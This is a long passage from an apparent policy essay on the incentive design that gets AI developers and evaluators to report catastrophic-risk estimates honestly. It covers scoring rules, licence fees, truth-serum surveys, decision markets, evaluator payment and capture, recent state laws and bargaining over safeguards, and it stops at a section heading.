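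The regulator could pay the developer in advance and reclaim the money after an incident, because adding a fixed sum leaves a scoring rule proper. But it would give an honest developer about $46 billion, and usually never get it back, to find out whether $300 million of safeguards were worth buying. Money may not motivate forecasters at all if they expect a catastrophe to make it worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that asks an employee to forecast whether it will go bankrupt and promises to pay for the forecast next quarter. The employee should report a probability of zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay.

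Scoring works better on more likely events. Suppose further study after the release can establish whether the model is dangerous, and the regulator scores the developer on that question. A developer that believes the evaluator's 20% estimate has to report 7.5% or less to avoid the safeguards. Under a logarithmic scoring rule scaled by $1.75 billion, reporting 7.5% costs the developer an expected $140 million, which cancels the gain from avoiding them. If the model proves dangerous, the developer owes about $4.5 billion, which it can pay as long as no incident has already ruined it. The regulator doesn't need to study every model, but if it studied only one in four, the charges would have to be four times as large.

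### Taking away the gain from a low estimate

Ordinary scoring rules assume that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who also care what the listener decides. In one example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before choosing a park or a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that, to elicit truthful forecasts, the payment must equal an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision.

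This suggests a cheaper solution to the worked case. At a probability of 0.375%, skipping the safeguards saves the developer $300 million and adds $60 million to its expected damages, so it gains $240 million. If the regulator charges $240 million for permission to skip them, the developer will pay only if it believes the probability is below 0.375%, which is also society's threshold. A small additional scoring payment would give the developer a reason to report its exact belief. The developer also pays the charge before the release, while it still has money.

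The regulator has to know how much the developer stands to gain. If a rival would take $200 million of its business during the delay, the right charge is $440 million. Boutilier shows that small errors do limited damage, because if the regulator knows each of the forecaster's payoffs to within $50 million, the forecaster can gain at most $100 million by lying. The charge doesn't correct a sincere mistake, so a developer that really believed the risk was 0.1% would pay the $240 million and release the model unprotected.

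### Licences that only a safe developer would buy

A regulator can also charge developers a fee to take a test and let those that pass sell their product. If the fee is C and a release is worth R, a developer that knows its model is unsafe will not take the test when its chance of passing is at most C/R. With a $100 million fee and a $2 billion release, that limit is 5%, ignoring any damages.

The test in the worked case misses 10% of dangerous models. With a $100 million fee, an unsafe developer would therefore apply, because it would expect to earn $200 million before the fee. Raising the fee to $200 million would reduce its expected profit to zero, while a safe developer, which always passes this test, would still keep $1.8 billion.

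The idea comes from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to drug trials. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval of 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to make $40 million, so it does. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

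Bates and colleagues also estimate the expected profit from submitting a known placebo to the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming simplified versions of the agency's procedures and a trial cost of $50 million.

| Evidence required | Placebo's chance of approval | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
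| One trial with a stricter limit | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

More valuable products therefore need stricter tests or higher fees. If the release in the worked case were worth $20 billion, a $100 million fee would deter an unsafe developer only if its chance of passing the test were at most 0.5%.

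A licence can also allow more profit as the evidence improves. Bates and colleagues use e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the product is bad. If the permitted profit is the entry cost multiplied by an e-value, a bad applicant can't expect to recover more than it paid. They prove that these licences give the best worst-case result for a regulator that doesn't know how many applicants are bad.

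Developers may keep testing until they get a good result, which can make a clean test almost worthless as evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the licences to evidence that builds up over time and lets the applicant stop whenever it likes. Under this scheme, a bad applicant's chance of ever reaching an evidence score of *a* is at most 1/*a*. For example, a regulator could charge $100 million, then allow a limited release worth $500 million at a score of 10 and a full release worth another $1.5 billion at 30. Whenever it stopped testing, an unsafe developer would expect to earn at most 500/10 + 1,500/30 = $100 million, the same as the fee.

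These guarantees concern only the developer's profit, not harm to the public. An unsafe developer that applied anyway could still have up to a 10% chance of a limited release. The developer in the worked case also doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. If it accepts the 20% estimate and the test misses 5% of dangerous models, it expects to pass 81% of the time and will gladly pay the fee.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model applicants with uncertain beliefs of this kind and compare the results with drug approvals. They find that the regulator should consider applicants' expected profits when choosing its standard of evidence. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that a test's real error rate depends on applicants' risk tolerance as well as their beliefs, since high profits encourage applicants to try doubtful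 products.

### Why checklists break the licence

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh and colleagues describe an AI provider by its distribution of evidence, meaning how often its system produces each possible test result. They prove that a licence scheme can attract every compliant provider and deter every non-compliant one if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on the limit fails. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

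The set must be convex. If a provider uses one bad system half the time and another the other half, its licence is worth the average of what the two systems would earn. If neither system's expected earnings cover the entry fee, the mixture's don't either. So if the rules count the mixture as compliant, the scheme must either turn it away or let in at least one of the bad systems.

A checklist usually creates this problem because a provider fails if it misses any one requirement. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 85% of requests for help with biological weapons and more than 85% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

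| | Biological requests refused | Cyberattack requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | Fails |
| Model B | 80% | 100% | Fails |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 90% | 90% | Passes |

Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as a way around regulation, because neither model has improved. That is debatable here, since the mixture does refuse 90% of each kind of request. Either way, the licence scheme fails, because it can't accept the mixture while deterring both A and B.

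The regulator can ban every mixture of non-compliant systems, but this also excludes a single model that itself refuses 90% of both kinds of request. It can instead replace the checklist with a required average above 90%. This excludes A, B and the mixture, but it allows a model that refuses 100% of biological requests and only 82% of cyberattack requests. When the dangers are this different, a high score on one is a poor reason to accept a low score on the other.

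In the first of three experiments testing their approach, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that mixed three prohibited distributions. A regulator that checked the mixture against each distribution separately granted the provider a profitable licence. Checking it against every mixture of the three made the provider stay out.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the water birds in the training data appear against water. A model that relied on the background could not earn back its entry fee of 15 units, while a model trained to depend less on it reached the maximum licence of 250.

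In the third demonstration, the regulator required the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to be below 0.6. Its licences used a simple measure that tended to overstate the gap, so providers joined only when their true gap was about 0.45 or less. The scheme kept out providers that broke the rule, but also some that met it. These demonstrations are useful, but they use small problems and don't show how to turn the risk of a $100 billion incident into a suitable set of test results.

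### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, pays people for their answers without waiting to find out the truth. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. They earn a prediction score for how accurate their predictions are, and an information score for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted.

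*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the group chooses. If people predicted, on average, that 25% would choose it, the answer is surprisingly common, and its information score is ln(50/25), or 0.69. If they predicted 75%, the score is ln(50/75), or −0.41.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately considers a risk high will expect more colleagues to consider it high than an expert who considers it low would. Each expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share that expert's view, and expects to score best by stating it.

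The main assumptions of *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) are that respondents start from the same beliefs, receive independent evidence about the truth and belong to a large group. Under these assumptions, honest answering is an equilibrium and earns a higher average information score than any other equilibrium.

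*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using this method to price government cover for AI disasters. Developers training models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Developers could then convey what their private information implies about risk without revealing it. Some of the fees would fund safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that attracted many contributors.

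In the worked case, cover for the $80 billion that the developer can't pay would cost $800 million at a 1% probability and $160 million with safeguards. The developer would buy the safeguards if they lowered its fee. But Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. He criticises nuclear indemnity fees for depending only on a plant's power output, but his own fee could have a similar fault unless the survey also distinguished developers with safeguards from those without.

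Developers would also want low estimates. Trout suggests paying much more for good answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second option removes the reason to understate the risk but adds a reason to overstate it, because higher estimates would raise rivals' fees. He also wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, so that everyone expects honest answers. But those experts lack much of the private information the survey is meant to uncover.

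He would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from running their own survey of the experts beforehand. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies how large a group must be to profit from colluding against peer prediction, a related method that compares people's answers. In one example, 100 people choose between two answers, and on average two-thirds of them privately hold the more common opinion. With the payments in that example, 28 people who agreed always to give the more common answer would earn more on average than by being honest. If members joined only when they would be no worse off whichever opinion they held, the group would need 45 people. Developers that also saved on fees could profit from colluding in a smaller group.

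Too few people may understand the most advanced AI systems for the Bayesian Truth Serum to work. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, explains that honesty is an equilibrium in a finite group if the group is large enough. How large depends on the respondents' initial beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. In one of the paper's training groups of AI responses, the answers had converged on a single option but the predictions hadn't, so the whole group received generous scores. Experts who all answered "low" while predicting more disagreement could also receive generous scores. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) reports that researchers have developed versions for small groups.

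Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, advises against using them in policy yet. He found the evidence sparse and weak, mainly because participants struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay.

Simpler methods have produced some encouraging results. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 people in which some could earn more by closely predicting the forecasts of a separate team with a good record. This group was significantly more accurate than people who received no reward for accuracy. But the method discourages people from using information that the other team lacks, such as a developer's private test results.

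### When a forecast changes the decision

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 after an incident and trades at one cent, the price implies a probability of about 1%. In a version that Boutilier describes, each trader can replace the current forecast with a new one, and gains or loses according to how much the new forecast raises or lowers the score.

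In a market with a $1 billion logarithmic scale, a developer that believed the risk was 1% could push the forecast down to 0.1% at an expected cost of $14 million. It would still gain if the lower forecast let it avoid $140 million in safeguards. Other traders could profit by pushing the forecast back up if they had enough money and good information, which is an advantage over asking the developer alone. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) points out that ordinary prediction markets don't account for the decision people will make with the forecast. It also discusses earlier research on participants who can influence the event. Preventing harmful actions can cost up to n times as much with n participants as with one.

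A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards whenever the market's forecast is above 0.375%, and the safeguards reduce the probability from 1% to 0.2%. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 0.375% leads to a probability of 0.2%, and any other forecast leads to a probability of 1%.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a separate forecast for each possible decision can solve this problem. The market can forecast a 1% risk without safeguards and a 0.2% risk with them, and both figures stay correct whatever the regulator chooses. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the regulator's decision. It might fail if, for example, an alarming forecast also made the developer's staff more careful.

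A decision market bases a choice on such conditional forecasts and cancels trades about the options not taken. Forecasts about those options are never tested, so forecasters can misreport them to steer the decision. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk is 0.3% without safeguards and 0.06% with them, and that the regulator would skip the safeguards if it saw these figures. An incident is easier to predict when it is less likely, so on a $1 billion Brier scale the forecaster's expected charge is about $3 million without safeguards and $600,000 with them. The forecaster can therefore save about $2.4 million by claiming that the risk without safeguards is 5%, because the regulator would then require the safeguards and the claim would not be tested.

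*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions, though it constructs a class of rules that avoids this in its model. Boeken and colleagues propose giving forecasters a share of the decision-maker's gains and losses, plus a proper score. A forecaster with a 1% share of society's loss would need to be able to pay $1 billion after a $100 billion incident.

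A regulator could also choose at random, giving every option some chance, and pay more for correct forecasts about unlikely choices. In the worked case, a regulator that accepted the 1% estimate but skipped the safeguards once in every 100 decisions would cost society an average of only $5 million per decision. But it would have to explain to the public why it had sometimes released a model without safeguards it believed were worth buying.

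## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A regulator that doesn't trust a developer's own report can turn to an external evaluator. But in many industries, the company under examination pays the evaluator. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds. Economists have studied how such payments affect what auditors and agencies report.

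### Certificates that reveal little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that has no competitors and never lies. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri showed that the certifier can make the most money by disclosing almost nothing.

The earlier insurance example shows why. Three developers have test results that put the chance of danger at 4%, 20% and 36%, so accurate premiums would be $40 million, $200 million and $360 million. Suppose the insurer now trusts only a certifier's word. It assumes the worst about any developer without a certificate and charges that developer $360 million.

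| Certifier's policy | Best fee | Developers that pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every result | $160 million | Two | $320 million |
| Certify results of 20% or lower, without details | $240 million | Two | $480 million |
| Certify everyone who pays | $160 million | Three | $480 million |

If the certifier publishes every result, its certificate saves the safest developer $320 million and the middle one $160 million. It can't collect both amounts in full because it charges everyone the same fee. If it sells all three developers an identical certificate, the insurer learns nothing and charges each the average premium of $200 million. Each developer will then pay up to $160 million for the certificate. At that fee, the safest one pays $360 million in fee and premium, nine times what its risk warrants.

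A competing certifier could win over the safest developer by offering to publish the developer's result at a lower total cost. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

### Shopping for the best rating

Competition can also make ratings worse. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) modeled agencies that rate honestly but make random errors. The seller looks at several ratings and publishes the best one, and investors who take it at face value pay too much. When an asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree and the seller gains little by shopping around, but the gain grows with complexity because the ratings differ more.

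AI models are hard to rate in this sense. For example, METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold. In the worked case, a developer that privately consulted four evaluators with independent errors and published one clean result would mislead a regulator as much as a developer that ran the same test four times.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that can knowingly inflate ratings to win business, at some risk to their reputations. In this model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because a bond issuer can take its business to the more generous agency. Inflation is more likely when many investors trust ratings without question. In Lizzeri's model, by contrast, buyers understand each certifier's disclosure rule and allow for it. Competition between AI evaluators is therefore more likely to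 help if regulators and insurers know how each evaluator works.

Bolton and his co-authors proposed that issuers pay before they learn their rating and that agencies publish every rating. An agency would then earn the same fee for a bad rating as for a good one, and an issuer couldn't hide a bad rating.

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz, 2017) argues that sellers, not buyers, should pay for certification whenever transparency benefits society. Buyers have reason to suspect a seller that could buy a certificate but doesn't, so the option is informative even when nobody uses it. Buyers, by contrast, pay for an inspection only when they are in doubt, so a certifier that depends on them profits from leaving some doubt in the market. The paper assumes an honest certifier, however, so its result gives little support to charging sellers where the main worry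 is that the fee will corrupt the report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, which profit from accurate estimates, are a natural choice to hire AI auditors. But an insurer with a $50 million policy and a 1% probability of an incident expects to pay $500,000 in claims, so it would pay at most that much, even for a perfect evaluation. In the worked case, society would gain $740 million from the same evaluation.

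### What happened when a rating agency changed who paid

In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose, and the difference disappeared.

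The increase occurred only among bonds that gave the agency more reason to be generous, because it could expect higher fees or because the bonds were of lower quality. That pattern makes the fee a more convincing explanation than a general change in the agency's methods. The comparison doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, since Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before 1974.

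Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recount how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

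The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants choose and pay the auditors who report their pollution to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants often paid less for an audit than it would cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

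The researchers studied all 473 plants that needed audits in two heavily polluted regions. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used a new audit system, while the others kept the old one.

| Change under the new system | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants could choose a lenient auditor |
| A central fund paid auditors a flat fee that covered proper measurement | Auditors depended on the plants and often charged too little to do the work |
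| Technical experts repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits | Nobody checked the readings |
| Auditors earned a bonus for accuracy in the second year | Careful work paid no better than careless work |

The repeat visits, called back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks. The experts measured the same pollutants at the same places, so the researchers could compare each auditor's figures with the experts'.

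Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Roughly six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by about 0.21 standard deviations. This reduction is modest, but the experiment changed only the audits, not the pollution limits.

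A second part of the experiment raised government inspections from roughly two to four a year per plant. The regulator cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps separated an inspection from any penalty. Better information about AI models could have a similarly weak effect if developers can still release the models whatever evaluators find.

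Anyone who wants to copy the new audit system can't tell from the experiment which changes are needed, because the same plants received all of them. Central payment might have achieved little without back-checks, because an auditor who receives a flat fee whatever it reports can save money by skipping the measurements. Back-checks might have worked even if plants had kept paying the auditors, provided the penalty for false reports was large enough. With a 20% chance of a check, an auditor who would gain $1 million from a false report must expect to lose more than $5 million if caught.

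In AI, some of these changes would be much easier to make than others. Governments could set up a central fund using existing legal tools, but repeating an evaluation requires a second team with the same skills and access.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

Another idea is to pay evaluators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) explains how this can backfire. In its model, a government wants AI auditors to invest in good methods but can't tell which ones have. AI companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be.

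When auditors earn a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a lax auditor does better than a good one. Companies behave safely if they face a good auditor, so it finds no violations, and a lax auditor fails to notice when they cut corners in response to its laxness. Neither earns a bounty, but the lax auditor avoids the cost of good methods.

The alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back from those that miss unsafe behaviour. The table shows each auditor's profit when good methods cost 1 unit, the payment is 1.2 units and a lax auditor misses all unsafe behaviour.

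| Payment scheme | Good auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, no auditor invested in good methods, and companies stayed unsafe even where caution would have been better for society. Withdrawable payments led many but not all auditors to invest and made companies safer, but also slowed some development that was worth the risk. The benefits were smaller when only about 10 companies competed, which is closer to the number building the most advanced models.

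Withdrawable payments work better only if the government finds out about misses. If it discovers a share *d* of them, a lax auditor keeps an average of 1.2 × (1 − *d*), and a good auditor earns more only if *d* is above about 83%. In the worked case, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing an incident. If incidents were the only way to discover a miss, the payment would have to be more than 20 times the cost of good auditing. A government therefore needs its own way to check for misses, and Bova and colleagues warn that it would have to monitor the AI market closely.

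### Two simulated cases of a captured evaluator

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an evaluator that earns money from the developers it tests. Six developers compete on a public leaderboard over 40 monthly rounds. They can pay to submit several versions of a model, and the evaluator publishes the best score. Paying developers also get early information about how new tests are scored.

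The researchers ran one version of the simulation in which fixed rules controlled all the organisations, and another in which language models made decisions for the developers, funders and regulator.

| | Fixed rules | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with each kind of evaluator | 30 | 2 |
| Change in market concentration when developers paid the evaluator | +0.041 | −0.029 |

Market concentration here ranges from near 0 for many small companies to 1 for a monopoly. The two methods give conflicting results on whether paying the evaluator helps the largest developers, and Dave and colleagues consider neither effect established.

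The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened in both language-model runs, by about 0.01 on average. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while slightly reducing the share of its budget spent on safety. Two runs are too few to tell whether this would usually happen, and a wider gap is unsurprising when the simulation publishes only each developer's best score. The simulation can suggest what to look for in real markets, but it offers no evidence of how large the problem is.

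### How AI evaluators are paid now

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments and depends on donations. Developers still decide who may examine their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Donors can also have opinions about AI, and Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts of interest harder to detect than financial ones.

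Anthropic chose a more conventional arrangement in September 2026, when it commissioned the consulting firm Accenture to build a practice that evaluates its models from inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Accenture may also have a conflict of interest beyond the fee. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture therefore stands to gain when its clients trust Claude, and this would still be true if a neutral fund paid for the evaluation.

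The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed a similar problem in US accounting by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to follow the same principle. Their proposal covers advice and help with fixing problems, but a strict version would also have to cover joint sales.

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation, including rules on access and on pay that depends on the result. Under the standard, people should not evaluate a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. These rules are sensible for individuals, but they don't stop a developer from choosing the organisation it expects to be most lenient.

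The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also leaves the choice of evaluator to them. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent evaluation.

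### What the new state laws change

California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. They regulate different parts of the market, according to Kalkar and colleagues' summary.

| Law | Effect on evaluators | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Those that want official status must obtain it from a state agency by 2028, by showing expertise, independence and documented methods | None has to use an evaluator |
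| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | None has to use an auditor because of registration alone |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors must be qualified and independent | Large developers must have their assessments of catastrophic risk audited every year from 2028 |

California's approval system may keep out incompetent or openly conflicted evaluators, but a developer can still choose the most lenient one on the approved list or hire none. If approved evaluators become common and affordable, regulators and insurers will have more reason to distrust a developer that avoids them.

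Illinois requires large developers to be audited, but they still hire their own auditors. Once every large developer has had an audit, having one reveals nothing about safety, so outsiders can learn only from what the auditor reports and how strict it is known to be.

Protecting approved developers from liability would make lenient evaluators more valuable to them unless the law also controlled who chose the evaluators. An early draft of SB 813 offered certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage, but Kalkar and colleagues mention no such protection in their summary of the final law. In the worked case, complete protection from liability would be worth $200 million to the developer at a 1% probability of an incident. The safeguards cost $300 million, so the developer would turn down a certificate that required them but would pay up to $200 million for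 one that didn't.

### A common fund for evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system much like the one in Gujarat. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose an evaluator for each job. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but couldn't pick the replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of the work regardless of the findings, so an evaluator wouldn't earn more by finding more faults, which avoids the problem with bounties.

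The proposal is modelled on existing arrangements in which drug companies pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, some of which might receive money from such a fund. Brundage and colleagues list a fund run by a regulator among several options but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

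An evaluator that fears losing the developer's business can stay silent at a 20% chance of danger. A fund that assigned work regardless of past findings would remove that fear. But if the evaluator faced no penalty for false alarms, it would do best to raise an alarm at any chance of danger, however small. The fund therefore needs some way to penalise carelessness, whether it leads to missed dangers or false alarms.

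Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, and organisations tend to specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI systems. For some tests, the administrator might have only one or two qualified evaluators to choose from.

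### Checking what an AI evaluator reports

The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's work by measuring the pollution again. Investors can check a rating agency's record over many bonds by counting how many borrowers eventually default. There is no similar way to check an evaluator's estimate that a single AI model has a 1% chance of an incident. If no incident happens, the estimate may have been right, ten times too high or ten times too low.

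Some of the work behind the estimate is easier to check. A second team can repeat a test on the same model version and see whether the results are similar. This would catch an evaluator that invented its data or used only a few easy questions, though both teams could miss the same fault.

A regulator could also give an evaluator models in which it had hidden faults. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing practice cases into evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators don't know when they are being checked. In the worked case, a test must catch about 68% of dangerous models to be worth anything. Suppose the regulator hides one fault in each of 20 models and requires the evaluator to find at least 14. An evaluator that catches 90% of such faults would fail about once in 400 attempts, while one that catches half would pass about 6% of the time.

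Such checks could support an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat, as long as they included some safe models to catch evaluators that fail every model. The hidden faults would also have to resemble the ones that matter in practice, and nobody knows what a future model's most dangerous faults will look like. Even a perfect score would not confirm the two figures behind the evaluator's 1% estimate: the 20% chance that this model is dangerous and the 5% chance that a dangerous model causes an incident.

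## What would a developer and an evaluator agree on if they bargained?

An evaluator that reports a 1% risk usually can't order the developer to install safeguards, but it may be able to negotiate for them. Suppose that in the worked case the evaluator bargains on behalf of the public, meaning everyone except the developer, and can offer public money.

### Splitting the gain

At a 1% probability, the $300 million safeguards cost the developer $140 million more than they save it, so it would need to be paid at least that much to install them. They save the public an expected $640 million, so the public would pay up to that much. Any payment between the two amounts leaves both sides better off.

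John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one agreement from such a range. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. For a payment of t million dollars, that product is

(t − 140) × (640 − t)

The product of the two sides' gains is largest when t is 390, so the public pays $390 million and each side gains $250 million. Nash proved that maximizing this product is the only rule that meets four conditions. No alternative agreement may be better for both sides. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. Changing the units in which a party measures its utility must not change the outcome, and neither must removing agreements that the rule would not have chosen.

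A generalised version lets one side take more than half of the gain. *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott, 2018) applies it to lawsuits. A developer with enough bargaining power to take 80% of the gain would receive $540 million.

The developer can also get more by understating the risk. If it estimates the risk at 0.1%, or claims to, then on that estimate the safeguards save it only $16 million, and it needs a payment of at least $284 million to install them. The equal split then rises to $462 million, so a developer that privately accepts the 1% estimate gains $72 million by claiming 0.1%.

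Understating the risk works only while the evaluator keeps its own estimate. If the developer persuaded the evaluator that the risk was 0.1%, the public would pay no more than $64 million and there would be no deal. Understatement can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. If both sides privately put the risk at 0.4%, the developer would need $236 million and the public would pay up to $256 million. But a developer that claimed 0.1% would ask for at least $284 million, which is more than the public would pay.

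The payment needn't be cash. A regulator could waive a fee, reduce the developer's liability or approve the release sooner. Liability relief is worth little here, because the developer's expected damages are only $40 million once the safeguards are in place. Faster approval could be worth more. If a slow review would lose the developer $200 million of business to a rival, avoiding the delay would more than cover the $140 million it needs, though a hurried review may miss other faults.

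One objection to these deals is that they reward the developer for creating the risk. Under the equal split, a developer whose model has a 1% risk expects to earn $2.05 billion in total, after subtracting the cost of the safeguards and its remaining expected damages. If the agreed risk were 1.8%, the public would pay $582 million and the developer would expect to earn $2.21 billion, so it would profit from building a more dangerous model.

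Who pays for the safeguards depends on what happens if the talks fail. So far, the developer could then release the model without safeguards. Suppose instead that the law bars the release until the two sides agree. A release with safeguards is worth $1.66 billion to the developer and costs the public an expected $160 million, leaving out any benefit to users. The two sides still agree to use the safeguards, but if they split the $1.5 billion gain equally, the developer now buys them itself and also pays the public $910 million.

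### When caution helps a bargainer

A bargainer who fears losing a deal usually accepts worse terms. Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that this is true when the parties divide something certain, but the effect can reverse when an agreement might leave the cautious party worse off than no agreement.

For example, a developer may need the public's consent to release a model. If they agree on a release, the developer has a 0.2% chance of losing $20 billion, a loss far worse than not releasing the model. The table shows how much the developer pays the public under Nash's solution, and how much it would pay if it instead owed its expected damages of $40 million for certain. The cautious developer has the exponential utility described earlier, with a T of $10 billion.

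| Developer | Fixed bill of $40 million | 0.2% chance of losing $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | $910 million | $910 million |
| Cautious | $924 million | $879 million |

With a fixed bill, the cautious developer pays $14 million more to secure the deal. With a real chance of ruin, it pays $31 million less because it needs compensation for accepting the risk. Lucy White (2008) found a related effect in *Prudence in Bargaining*. A party that will hold a risky share can win a larger share if it is "prudent", meaning that risk makes an extra dollar more valuable to it.

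A cautious developer gets a worse deal if it can release the model without one, because it bears the larger risk if bargaining fails. With a T of $20 billion, it would install the safeguards for as little as $28 million, and the split would give it about $333 million instead of $390 million. A developer that strongly fears an incident therefore does better to hide that fear when safeguards are optional and to stress it when the release needs permission.

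### Lessons from lawsuits

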